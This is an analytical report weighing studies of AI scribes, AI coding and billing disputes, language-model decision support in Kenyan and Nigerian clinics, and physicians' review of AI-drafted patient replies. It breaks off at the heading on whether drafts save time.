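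Total time in the record fell by less than time spent on notes, so clinicians probably used some of the saved minutes for other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have been checking notes, answering messages or reviewing test results.

Scribes did not significantly reduce work outside scheduled hours, which researchers have linked to burnout. The estimate was 3.1 fewer minutes, with a confidence interval from 6.8 fewer to 0.5 more. The reduction was significant in some of the study's alternative analyses, so a small benefit is possible.

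Clinicians with scribes also had 0.49 more visits a week than the comparison group's trend would predict. Visits fell in both groups during the study, but slightly less among clinicians with scribes. None of the centres required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe.

These averages include many clinicians who rarely used the software. Only about a third of those with a scribe were known to use it for at least half of their visits. These frequent users saved 21.3 minutes in the record and had 1.0 more visits a week. Primary care clinicians saved 25.0 minutes, while the saving among surgeons was too small to distinguish from zero. Frequent users may be the clinicians whose work best suits a scribe, so hospitals that push others to use it more may not get the same savings.

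At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and volunteers may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect the results. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and Rotenstein and colleagues summarise two, each at a single site. The first compared two scribe products with no scribe. Time on notes fell by 9.5 per cent with one product, but the other showed no such reduction. In the second trial, after the researchers excluded outliers, a scribe significantly reduced total time in the record but not after-hours work.

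The 9.5 per cent saving in the first trial is close to the 10 per cent at the five centres, so a modest saving is probably real, though it depends on the product. Two non-randomised studies, each at one health system, reported larger reductions in time on notes per appointment, 15.9 per cent in one and 20.4 per cent in the other. The second study also found 30 per cent less after-hours work. A hospital that relied on these two studies would probably overestimate the time it would save.

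### A much larger gain at one network

Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 doctors at a six-hospital academic network from May 2024 to November 2025. The network gave doctors access to the Abridge scribe in stages, without telling them in advance exactly when they would get it. The study compared doctors who had access with those still waiting.

Each month, doctors with access to AI scribes had five or six more appointments and billed about three more visits at the two highest levels of complexity. Their billed work rose by about 35 work relative value units (wRVUs) a month. The paper reports this as a rise of roughly 20 per cent, but 35 is about 15 per cent of the earlier monthly average of 226.8.

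A third study comes from the University of California, San Francisco, one of the five centres in the Rotenstein study. UCSF reports that 698 physicians who adopted scribes billed 5.8 per cent more relative value units and had 2.8 per cent more visits than 867 who did not. About half of the gain therefore came from billing more for each visit.

| Study | Clinicians | Comparison | Extra visits | Extra billed work |
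|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581 at five centres | Mostly volunteers, and clinicians without a scribe | 0.49 a week | $167 a month from office visits |
| UCSF | 1,565 at one centre | Adopters and non-adopters | 0.80 a week | 1.81 units a week |
| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868 at one network | Doctors with access, and doctors still waiting | 5 to 6 a month | 35 units a month |

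The results for visits are fairly easy to reconcile. Five or six a month is about 1.3 a week, not far above the 1.0 among frequent users at the five centres. Local conditions could explain the rest. Doctors whose bonuses depend on wRVUs have a reason to fill saved time with patients, while those on fixed salaries may prefer to go home earlier. How doctors got access probably does not explain the gap, because volunteers would likely gain more from a scribe than doctors who received one when their turn came.

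The results for billed work are much further apart. Rotenstein and colleagues counted only payments for office visits, at Medicare rates, whereas wRVUs also cover procedures and other billed services. The San Francisco figures imply about $32 per wRVU. At that rate, $167 a month is worth about five wRVUs, compared with monthly gains of about eight in San Francisco and 35 in the network.

The extra visits are too few to explain such a large gain. A short, simple office visit earns 1.30 wRVUs and a long, complex one 2.80. If doctors billed all six extra visits at 2.80 and also moved three existing visits up from 1.30 to 2.80, they would gain about 21 units. The other 14 would have to come from work such as procedures, and it is less clear how a program that writes notes would increase those.

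Doctors with access also produced an average of only 29 AI-drafted notes a month. If the scribe caused the whole gain, each of those notes added 1.2 units, almost as much as an additional short visit. More likely, something else at the network contributed or the estimate is too high. The study is an early version, with a fuller analysis of the health records planned, and Abridge provided administrative support. Until stronger evidence appears, a hospital should expect a gain of a few per cent.

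Aslim and colleagues conclude that the rise in complex visits reflects care that doctors delivered. They argue that scribes record visits more completely, so doctors can bill for work they used to leave out. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing bills with recordings. Insurers and hospitals disagree about the same question on a much larger scale.

### The dispute over higher bills

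AI can raise medical bills in at least two ways. A scribe may record more of what happened in an office visit and suggest a higher billing level. In hospitals, AI tools help with coding, which means translating a patient's record into the codes on a bill. These tools search the record for additional diagnoses, some of which move the stay into a higher-paying category. "Upcoding" means billing for more than the patient's condition or care justifies.

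The best-known estimate in the dispute comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, which published its analysis of hospital stays in September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, reports that hospitals billed 37 per cent of stays as medically complex at the beginning of 2023 and 40 per cent at the end of 2025. The association estimated that this increase cost its members $942 million. About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay.

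One of these was anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, after major bowel surgery. Hospitals diagnosed it much more often without a matching increase in blood transfusions. The association concluded that AI was finding more conditions to bill for in patients who were no sicker. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that some of the increase might be correct coding. She thought upcoding was more likely, because similar hospitals with similar patients had begun to bill differently.

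An earlier analysis, from March 2026, examined women admitted to give birth. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* reports that the share diagnosed with anaemia from blood loss rose from about 4 per cent to over 12 per cent at the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest. Transfusion rates barely changed.

The March analysis is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The analysts grouped hospitals by how fast their severe diagnoses had grown, not by whether they used AI (BenefitsPRO, 2026). Hospitals chosen for fast growth will show a large increase whatever its cause. The link to AI came from suppliers' announcements and surveys of hospitals, according to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. Hiring more coders or reminding doctors to record anaemia could have produced the same increase.

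The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, calls claims about AI and higher coding unsubstantiated and points to an older and sicker population as the explanation. The association later objected that the insurers' analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools' effects on quality, access or spending, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Companies that sell the tools say their products correct years of incomplete records, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

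An ageing population could account for part of a three-point rise in complex stays, but it cannot explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled in three years among women giving birth at some hospitals. More complete records could explain that increase, and so could upcoding. The insurer and hospital associations both have money at stake, since insurers pay the bills and hospitals collect them.

In private, the two sides seem to agree that scribes raise bills. Trang (2026) describes a meeting held earlier in the year by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology. Its director, Caroline Pearson, said that the investors, insurers and health care providers there all considered it clear that scribes were increasing "coding intensity". The term can mean more diagnoses per visit or billing for more intensive services (UMN School of Public Health). The two sides still disagree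 about whether the higher bills are justified.

The institute published a broader report in October 2026. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the institute argues that AI has spread fastest where the usual payment system rewards it. Under fee-for-service payment, providers earn back the price of software that helps them bill more, but they may lose money on software that keeps patients out of hospital. The institute warns that AI will make American health care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry intervene. Kellermann and Jones made a similar complaint about electronic records in 2013.

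One of the report's examples is a health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). The figure appears to come from McLeod Health, which used a scribe called Suki. HIT Consultant had presented the same amount as evidence of Suki's value and attributed it to a shift in the billing levels of office visits. The gain is six times the average at the five academic centres, so it is probably closer to a best case than a typical result.

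The institute does not think any single payment method would solve the problem. Paying a fee each time a provider uses AI would probably increase spending sharply. A fixed payment per patient removes the reward for extra services but gives providers too little reason to pay for the initial changes to their work. Payments tied to patients' health might make that investment worthwhile. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency responsible for Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term but save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

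### Telling fuller records from inflated ones

A higher bill could result from a more complete record or an exaggerated one. The total isn't enough to tell which, but other evidence could help.

| Evidence | Fuller documentation | Inflated coding |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the visit | Contains the symptoms, examination and decisions that justify the bill | Lacks some of them |
| Test results and treatment | Clear abnormalities, with treatment where patients need it | Borderline results and no change in treatment |
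| Changes the software suggests | Some lower the bill | Nearly all raise it |
| Hospitals that face audits | Bills rise about as much as elsewhere | Bills rise less than elsewhere |

The recording is the best evidence of what happened in an office visit. Independent coders could bill a sample of visits from the recordings alone, without seeing the AI's note, and compare their bills with the ones doctors submitted. They would have to do this within 30 days of the visit if the hospital deletes recordings after that.

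For hospital stays, insurers look for what Gale calls "discordant care", in which diagnoses increase but the corresponding treatments do not. This helps them find suspicious bills, but it does not prove that a diagnosis is false, because many people with mild anaemia, for example, do not need a transfusion. A stronger test would compare the blood results of patients diagnosed with anaemia before and after the hospital started using the software. If the later patients have, on average, a much milder shortage of red blood cells, the hospital has lowered its threshold for recording the condition.

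Ganju and colleagues compared audited and unaudited hospitals after they introduced computerised order entry, and researchers could do the same for AI coding tools. Introducing the tools in random order would also help, because patients don't suddenly become sicker when their hospital turns on new software. This kind of rollout could show that the software raised bills, but coders would still have to judge whether the new bills were correct.

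Some higher bills will be accurate even though the patient gets no extra care. If a blood test shows mild anaemia after surgery and the billing rules allow the hospital to list it, the hospital records a real condition and the insurer pays more, but the patient's care stays the same. Healthcare Innovation's *Ambient Scribes Help With Burnout, But Financial Impact Unclear* reports that the Peterson institute had warned in an earlier report that higher coding might raise spending even when accurate. Better checking would not prevent this, because the problem is the payment rule.

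According to Pearson, insurers can pay the higher bills, pay for expensive visits at a lower billing level, or cut their payment rates (Advisory Board, 2026). Cutting rates for everyone would also penalise doctors who had not used AI to raise their bills. These doctors might then feel obliged to buy a scribe to recover the lost income, even if it saved them little time.

### How much of the draft doctors leave unchanged

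The doctor's review is meant to keep unsupported statements out of the record, whether they would affect a bill or later treatment. Aslim and colleagues report that, in the notes doctors kept, 80 to 90 per cent of the AI's text was unchanged, but doctors kept the AI's note in just 29 per cent of sessions. If kept and discarded notes were about the same length, around a quarter of the AI's text reached the record unchanged. Doctors may have rejected many bad drafts by discarding them, and the 80 to 90 per cent figure excludes those drafts.

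Doctors seem to have relied on the scribe more the longer they used it. The share of text they left unchanged was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months than in their first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve months. They also became 11.5 points more likely to keep the AI's note.

The size of the increase in unchanged text is doubtful. The paper reports a rise of 30.5 percentage points among primary care doctors, but it also describes their acceptance rate as starting at 80 to 85 per cent and staying roughly level. A 30-point rise from that level would take the rate above 100 per cent. The calculation may have included months before doctors had access, when acceptance was zero. Neither result is evidence that doctors edited more heavily as they gained experience.

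Aslim and colleagues think doctors learned to work with the scribe. A doctor might start describing her examination aloud, for example, which gives the software more information and improves the draft. Recordings did get about three minutes longer per note after six to twelve months. The supplier may also have improved its model during the study, or doctors may have learned which visits the scribe handles well. But a doctor who had stopped reading the drafts would also leave more text unchanged.

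Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, three of them wrong. A careful doctor who corrects only the three errors accepts 97 per cent of the text. A doctor who signs without reading accepts 100 per cent. A third doctor misses all three errors but rewrites 20 statements because she dislikes their style. She accepts 80 per cent, so she looks like the most careful of the three if care is measured by the share of text accepted.

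To tell justified trust from inattention, researchers need to know which statements in the drafts were wrong. They could plant errors in drafts and count how many of the errors doctors correct, as researchers have done with AI-drafted replies to patients. A hospital could also check a sample of drafts and signed notes against the recordings before deleting the recordings. If doctors leave more text unchanged and correct a smaller share of the errors, they are probably reading less carefully. They have good reason to edit less if they correct the same share as before and the drafts contain fewer errors.

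## Language models that check clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

At Penda Health, a network of 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model checks the clinician's note while the patient is still there, whereas an AI scribe drafts the note for the clinician to check. Doctors who later read the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the model's help. But a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients did not show that patients did better. In a similar project in Nigeria, physicians who had examined the patients themselves saw little improvement in the care plans.

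### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its record system to remind the officers of national guidelines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence rose from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year, helped by other improvements at the clinics. But the decision trees covered only some common conditions.

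In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which could comment on any patient. Officers had to click a button to get advice. They did so in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's own staff rated 100 of its responses and found none harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent). Officers' final notes contained 67 of those harmful recommendations. At the panel's rate, 100 responses should have included about eight harmful ones, so Penda's staff probably applied a more lenient standard.

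The second version, from January 2025, runs without a click. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. It adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics and summarise Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
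- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red means a serious concern. A window interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described a useful yellow signal in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect.

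Penda made several changes to avoid alert fatigue. Early tests produced too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history, so the team relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. They added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear. They also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. Timing also mattered, because when the software checked a plan only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the officer had often already explained it and found it awkward to change.

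Good design was not enough to make officers act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on some part of the record was red. In the first weeks this share was 35 to 40 per cent, about the same as among officers who could not see the alerts. Managers then coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and Penda made the software faster and more reliable. The share fell to 20 per cent among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who could not.

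### Fewer errors in the written notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the officers at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had access. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error.

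After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than officers without it. They also made 10 per cent fewer errors in tests and 32 per cent fewer in taking the history. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49 per cent of visits with the tool and 57 per cent without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29 per cent with it and 35 per cent without. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warned that the high starting error rates and an unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit.

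The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect instead of creating a false one, so it does not explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long for officers with AI Consult, compared with 490 for those without it. The largest improvement was in the history, where the score depends most on how much the officer writes down. An officer who had always asked about a child's vaccinations but never recorded the answer could improve her score by writing it down, without changing her care. Language models also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment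 errors (19 and 22 per cent) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that language models might rate the notes more favourably because officers had been revising them in response to another language model.

When called eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40 per cent of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 per cent compared with 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

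The strongest sign that AI Consult might save lives came from two deaths that Penda reviewed, in which the software had identified the danger. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer did not have access to the software. It was running silently and produced several red alerts that the officer could not see. The other was a baby with low oxygen. The software recommended oxygen, but at that time red alerts did not always appear on the officer's screen. Two cases are too few to estimate how many deaths the software would prevent.

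OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis. The next study was more independent of the company.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software, and 9,691 of their patients took part between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

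The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

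The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted figure favours AI. The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

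| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the clinic whose patients were sicker.

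The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### What a trial with few failures can show

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That target was ambitious, because many patients return with a virus that would have lingered whatever the officer did. The confidence interval runs from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 per cent increase, or from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, which makes a halving unlikely. The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be a good return on software that cost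 four cents a patient.

By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to have a good chance of confirming a 23 per cent reduction. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on these events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public the number was about 139,000.

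The trial may also have underestimated the benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, at many of the same clinics. Unless the officers stayed in the same groups, some of those working without AI Consult had just used it for up to 11 weeks. By the end of the earlier study, officers with access were making fewer red-alert mistakes on their first attempt, so those who then lost access may have kept some of what they had learned.

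The notes improved, as in the earlier study. The panel read 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the researchers found little change in particular decisions. Among patients with a fever, 42 per cent in the AI group and 46 per cent in the other group received the right treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers with AI also did not diagnose more high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

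Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, a difference larger than the cost of running the model. The running cost doesn't include building the software or coaching officers to use it.

### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered 71.6 per cent of these decisions unjustified.

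Doctors typically override four in five drug interaction alerts, and many of those overrides are reasonable. Officers rejected far fewer of the language model's alerts outright, but the panel judged most of their decisions unjustified. There were 716 unjustified decisions and only 232 refusals, so in at least 484 cases the panel objected to an officer who had followed some or all of the advice. Since most of the advice was good, the panel probably objected most often because the officer had done only part of what she should have.

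An officer might accept a new drug but skip a blood test because the patient could not afford it. She might also know something that is not in the notes. The panel and the model both worked from the record, so neither had access to what she observed in the room. One officer in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Such cases probably explain some of the 716 decisions but seem unlikely to explain most of them.

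Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being necessary. A suggestion to repeat a blood pressure reading could earn a good rating whether or not the officer had made a mistake, so the panel's 91.8 per cent is not the positive predictive value of the alerts. The earlier study provides a better check. Its physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the model's final colour code for treatment was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green.

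The colours are informative, but a third of the visits with a green tick still contained a treatment error. The students in the Lyell experiment relied too much on the absence of an alert, and a green tick is a more explicit reassurance. The treatment results suggest that AI Consult did more good than harm, but neither Kenyan study tested whether officers checked less carefully after a green tick.

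### The Nigerian study: a second examination

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the study did not rely only on notes. Later the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

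The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care for 95 per cent of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent. But the physicians found some error in 64 per cent of the original plans and in about 63 per cent of the revised ones. The rate of missing drugs fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38 per cent, while useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

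Laboratory tests provided a check on the plans that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Among patients with a test result or no symptoms, 49 had anaemia. The health workers ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of them before the advice and 5 after it, although they added 27 anaemia tests in all. The advice led them to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but it did not make treatment for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections significantly more accurate.

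For 59 patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written notes. The researchers had chosen these patients because the physician thought the original plan very harmful or saw a large difference between the two versions. The two kinds of reviewer reached different conclusions about the same plans:

| Effect of the model's advice | Academic doctors reading notes | Physicians who examined the patients |
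|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 15.8 points fewer | 3.6 points fewer |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | 12.5 points fewer | 5.0 points fewer |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | 8.4 points fewer | 6.5 points fewer |
| Plans judged less harmful than the other version | 25.4 points more | 7.1 points fewer |

All four effects were statistically significant for the academic doctors, but none were for the physicians. With so few patients, chance could explain part of the gap, especially for long-term harm.

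Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The researchers had told the model to give it low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble, but the model raised it anyway in the example they published. The academic doctors thought acting on it would bring large benefits. The physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets, or they may have given too little weight to the risk of a stroke ten years later. They had more information because they examined the patients, but they could still be wrong. They had ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the health workers had before the advice.

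### Following good and bad advice alike

The model made almost four recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to classify each one by whether it would move the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53 per cent would have moved it closer and 35 per cent further away. The effect of the rest was unclear.

Health workers are supposed to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, but they followed 37 per cent of the recommendations that moved their plans towards the physician's and 34 per cent of those that moved them away. When clinicians separate good suggestions from bad this weakly, their review mainly reduces the software's effect, good and bad, by about two-thirds.

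The study may understate how well health workers filter advice in practice. The health workers knew that a physician would treat every patient, so a careless choice could not hurt anyone. They also said they would normally have referred 77 per cent of these patients to a physician, which means many cases were beyond their usual work. But weak filtering makes sense even for a conscientious health worker, because she most needs advice when she does not know the answer, and she is then least able to tell whether the advice is good.

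Missing information in the notes was only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the model's advice about laboratory tests improved, but its advice about drugs hardly changed. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that conflicted with the physician's plan.

### Better notes and unchanged care

A language model can point out that a clinician's note is missing something. When the clinician adds the missing detail, a reviewer gives the note a better score. The patient benefits only if the clinician also does something differently, as Njeri did when she listened to the baby's heart. If she never records the fast heart rate, the model has nothing to flag and a reviewer reading the same note has no reason to suspect a missed heart defect.

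Chart review can find dangerous advice and contradictions, such as a prescription for a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. Better notes may also help the next clinician. But to learn whether the software improves care, a hospital needs evidence from outside the notes. It could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients without seeing the first clinician's plan, and add laboratory tests for common conditions. A trial would need tens of thousands of patients to confirm a change in treatment failures. The Nigerian study could measure changes in decisions with 660, but it could not show whether patients recovered faster, because the physicians treated all of them.

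Coaching makes independent evidence even more important. Penda ranked its officers by how often their visits ended with the signal still red. An officer can turn a red signal green by changing the treatment or by rewording the note, and both improve the officer's ranking equally.

### Newer models and other clinics

All of these studies used models that are now old. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the first version of AI Consult used GPT-4. The second version used GPT-4o in both Kenyan studies, and the trial used the May 2025 release. For the Nigerian study, the trial registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. The World Bank's (2025) record of the study's data lists GPT4, but the registry is probably right because it gives the exact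 version.

A newer model would probably help more in Nigeria than in Kenya. In Nigeria, nearly half of the recommendations failed to bring the plan closer to the physician's, so a better model could remove a lot of bad advice, though a model that knew more than the physician would also score badly on this measure. At Penda, the panel already approved of about 92 per cent of the red alerts, and officers fully followed only a fifth of them. Perfect advice would make little difference there unless officers acted on more of it, though a better model might catch errors that GPT-4o marked green.

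The need for speed also limits the choice of model. Penda used GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and the team cut the average response time to under three seconds. A model that reasons for a minute may give better advice, but it may arrive after the officer has sent the patient to the pharmacy.

Tests on written cases are an inexpensive way to compare newer models. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases. But a written case already contains the facts that a clinician would have to discover by questioning and examining the patient, so a high score does not show how a model will perform with a real officer's notes.

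The results may also differ at other clinics. Penda audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback, which leaves fewer mistakes for the software to catch than at a typical public clinic. But a typical public clinic may lack the managers and data that Penda used to get officers to respond to the alerts. Clinics without computers need a different kind of tool. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a hotline that rural health workers can call with questions. Workers get help only with what they think to ask about, so the hotline would not have prompted Njeri to check the baby's heart.

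In richer countries, doctors have more training and can consult specialists, so they may gain less from a second opinion. Many will also use AI differently, by opening a chatbot and asking it a question. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT free to verified medical professionals in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). The officers using the first version of AI Consult similarly had to click a button, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits.

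## Clinicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients

When a patient sends a message, the record system can use AI to draft a reply before the doctor opens the message, without the doctor asking for one. The doctor then edits the draft and sends it. In a 2025 simulation, primary care physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Studies in working clinics have found that the drafts save little or no time.

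### From the patient's question to the reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system worked at Stanford in 2023. When a message arrived, Epic's software sent it to an inexpensive language model, which sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medicines or paperwork. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote a draft using the instructions for that category, the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message with the draft and clicked either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

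The University of California, San Diego, used a similar system, which usually produced a draft within a minute. In one example from Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a patient wrote about a painful elbow, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, which was about the patient's knee. She wrote that X-rays were unlikely to show much unless the patient had fallen or taken a blow, and that she wanted to examine the elbow first.

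The San Diego replies also included a default statement that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the text. Unless the doctor deleted that statement, the patient would see it even if the doctor had sent the draft unchanged.

### The faulty drafts that physicians sent

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and their colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies. They asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts addressed to invented patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening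 complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only five noticed the problem with the child's reply, and only one corrected all four drafts. Depending on the draft, seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent it without any edits, so at least four others edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of checking would have counted those drafts as checked. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent thought them safe to use.

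The study had only 20 physicians, so the rates at which they missed errors are very uncertain. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from 41 to 85 per cent. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds doctors tend to miss. Every physician received drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. The Lyell experiment on prescribing avoided this problem by including cases without software.

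The physicians may also have been less careful than usual, because the patients were fictional and nobody could be hurt. In real clinics, doctors ignore most drafts and start with a blank reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a live pilot in which clinicians used 2.6 per cent of the drafts with little or no editing.

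An experiment with radiologists makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. Sánchez describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

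### Whether drafts save time

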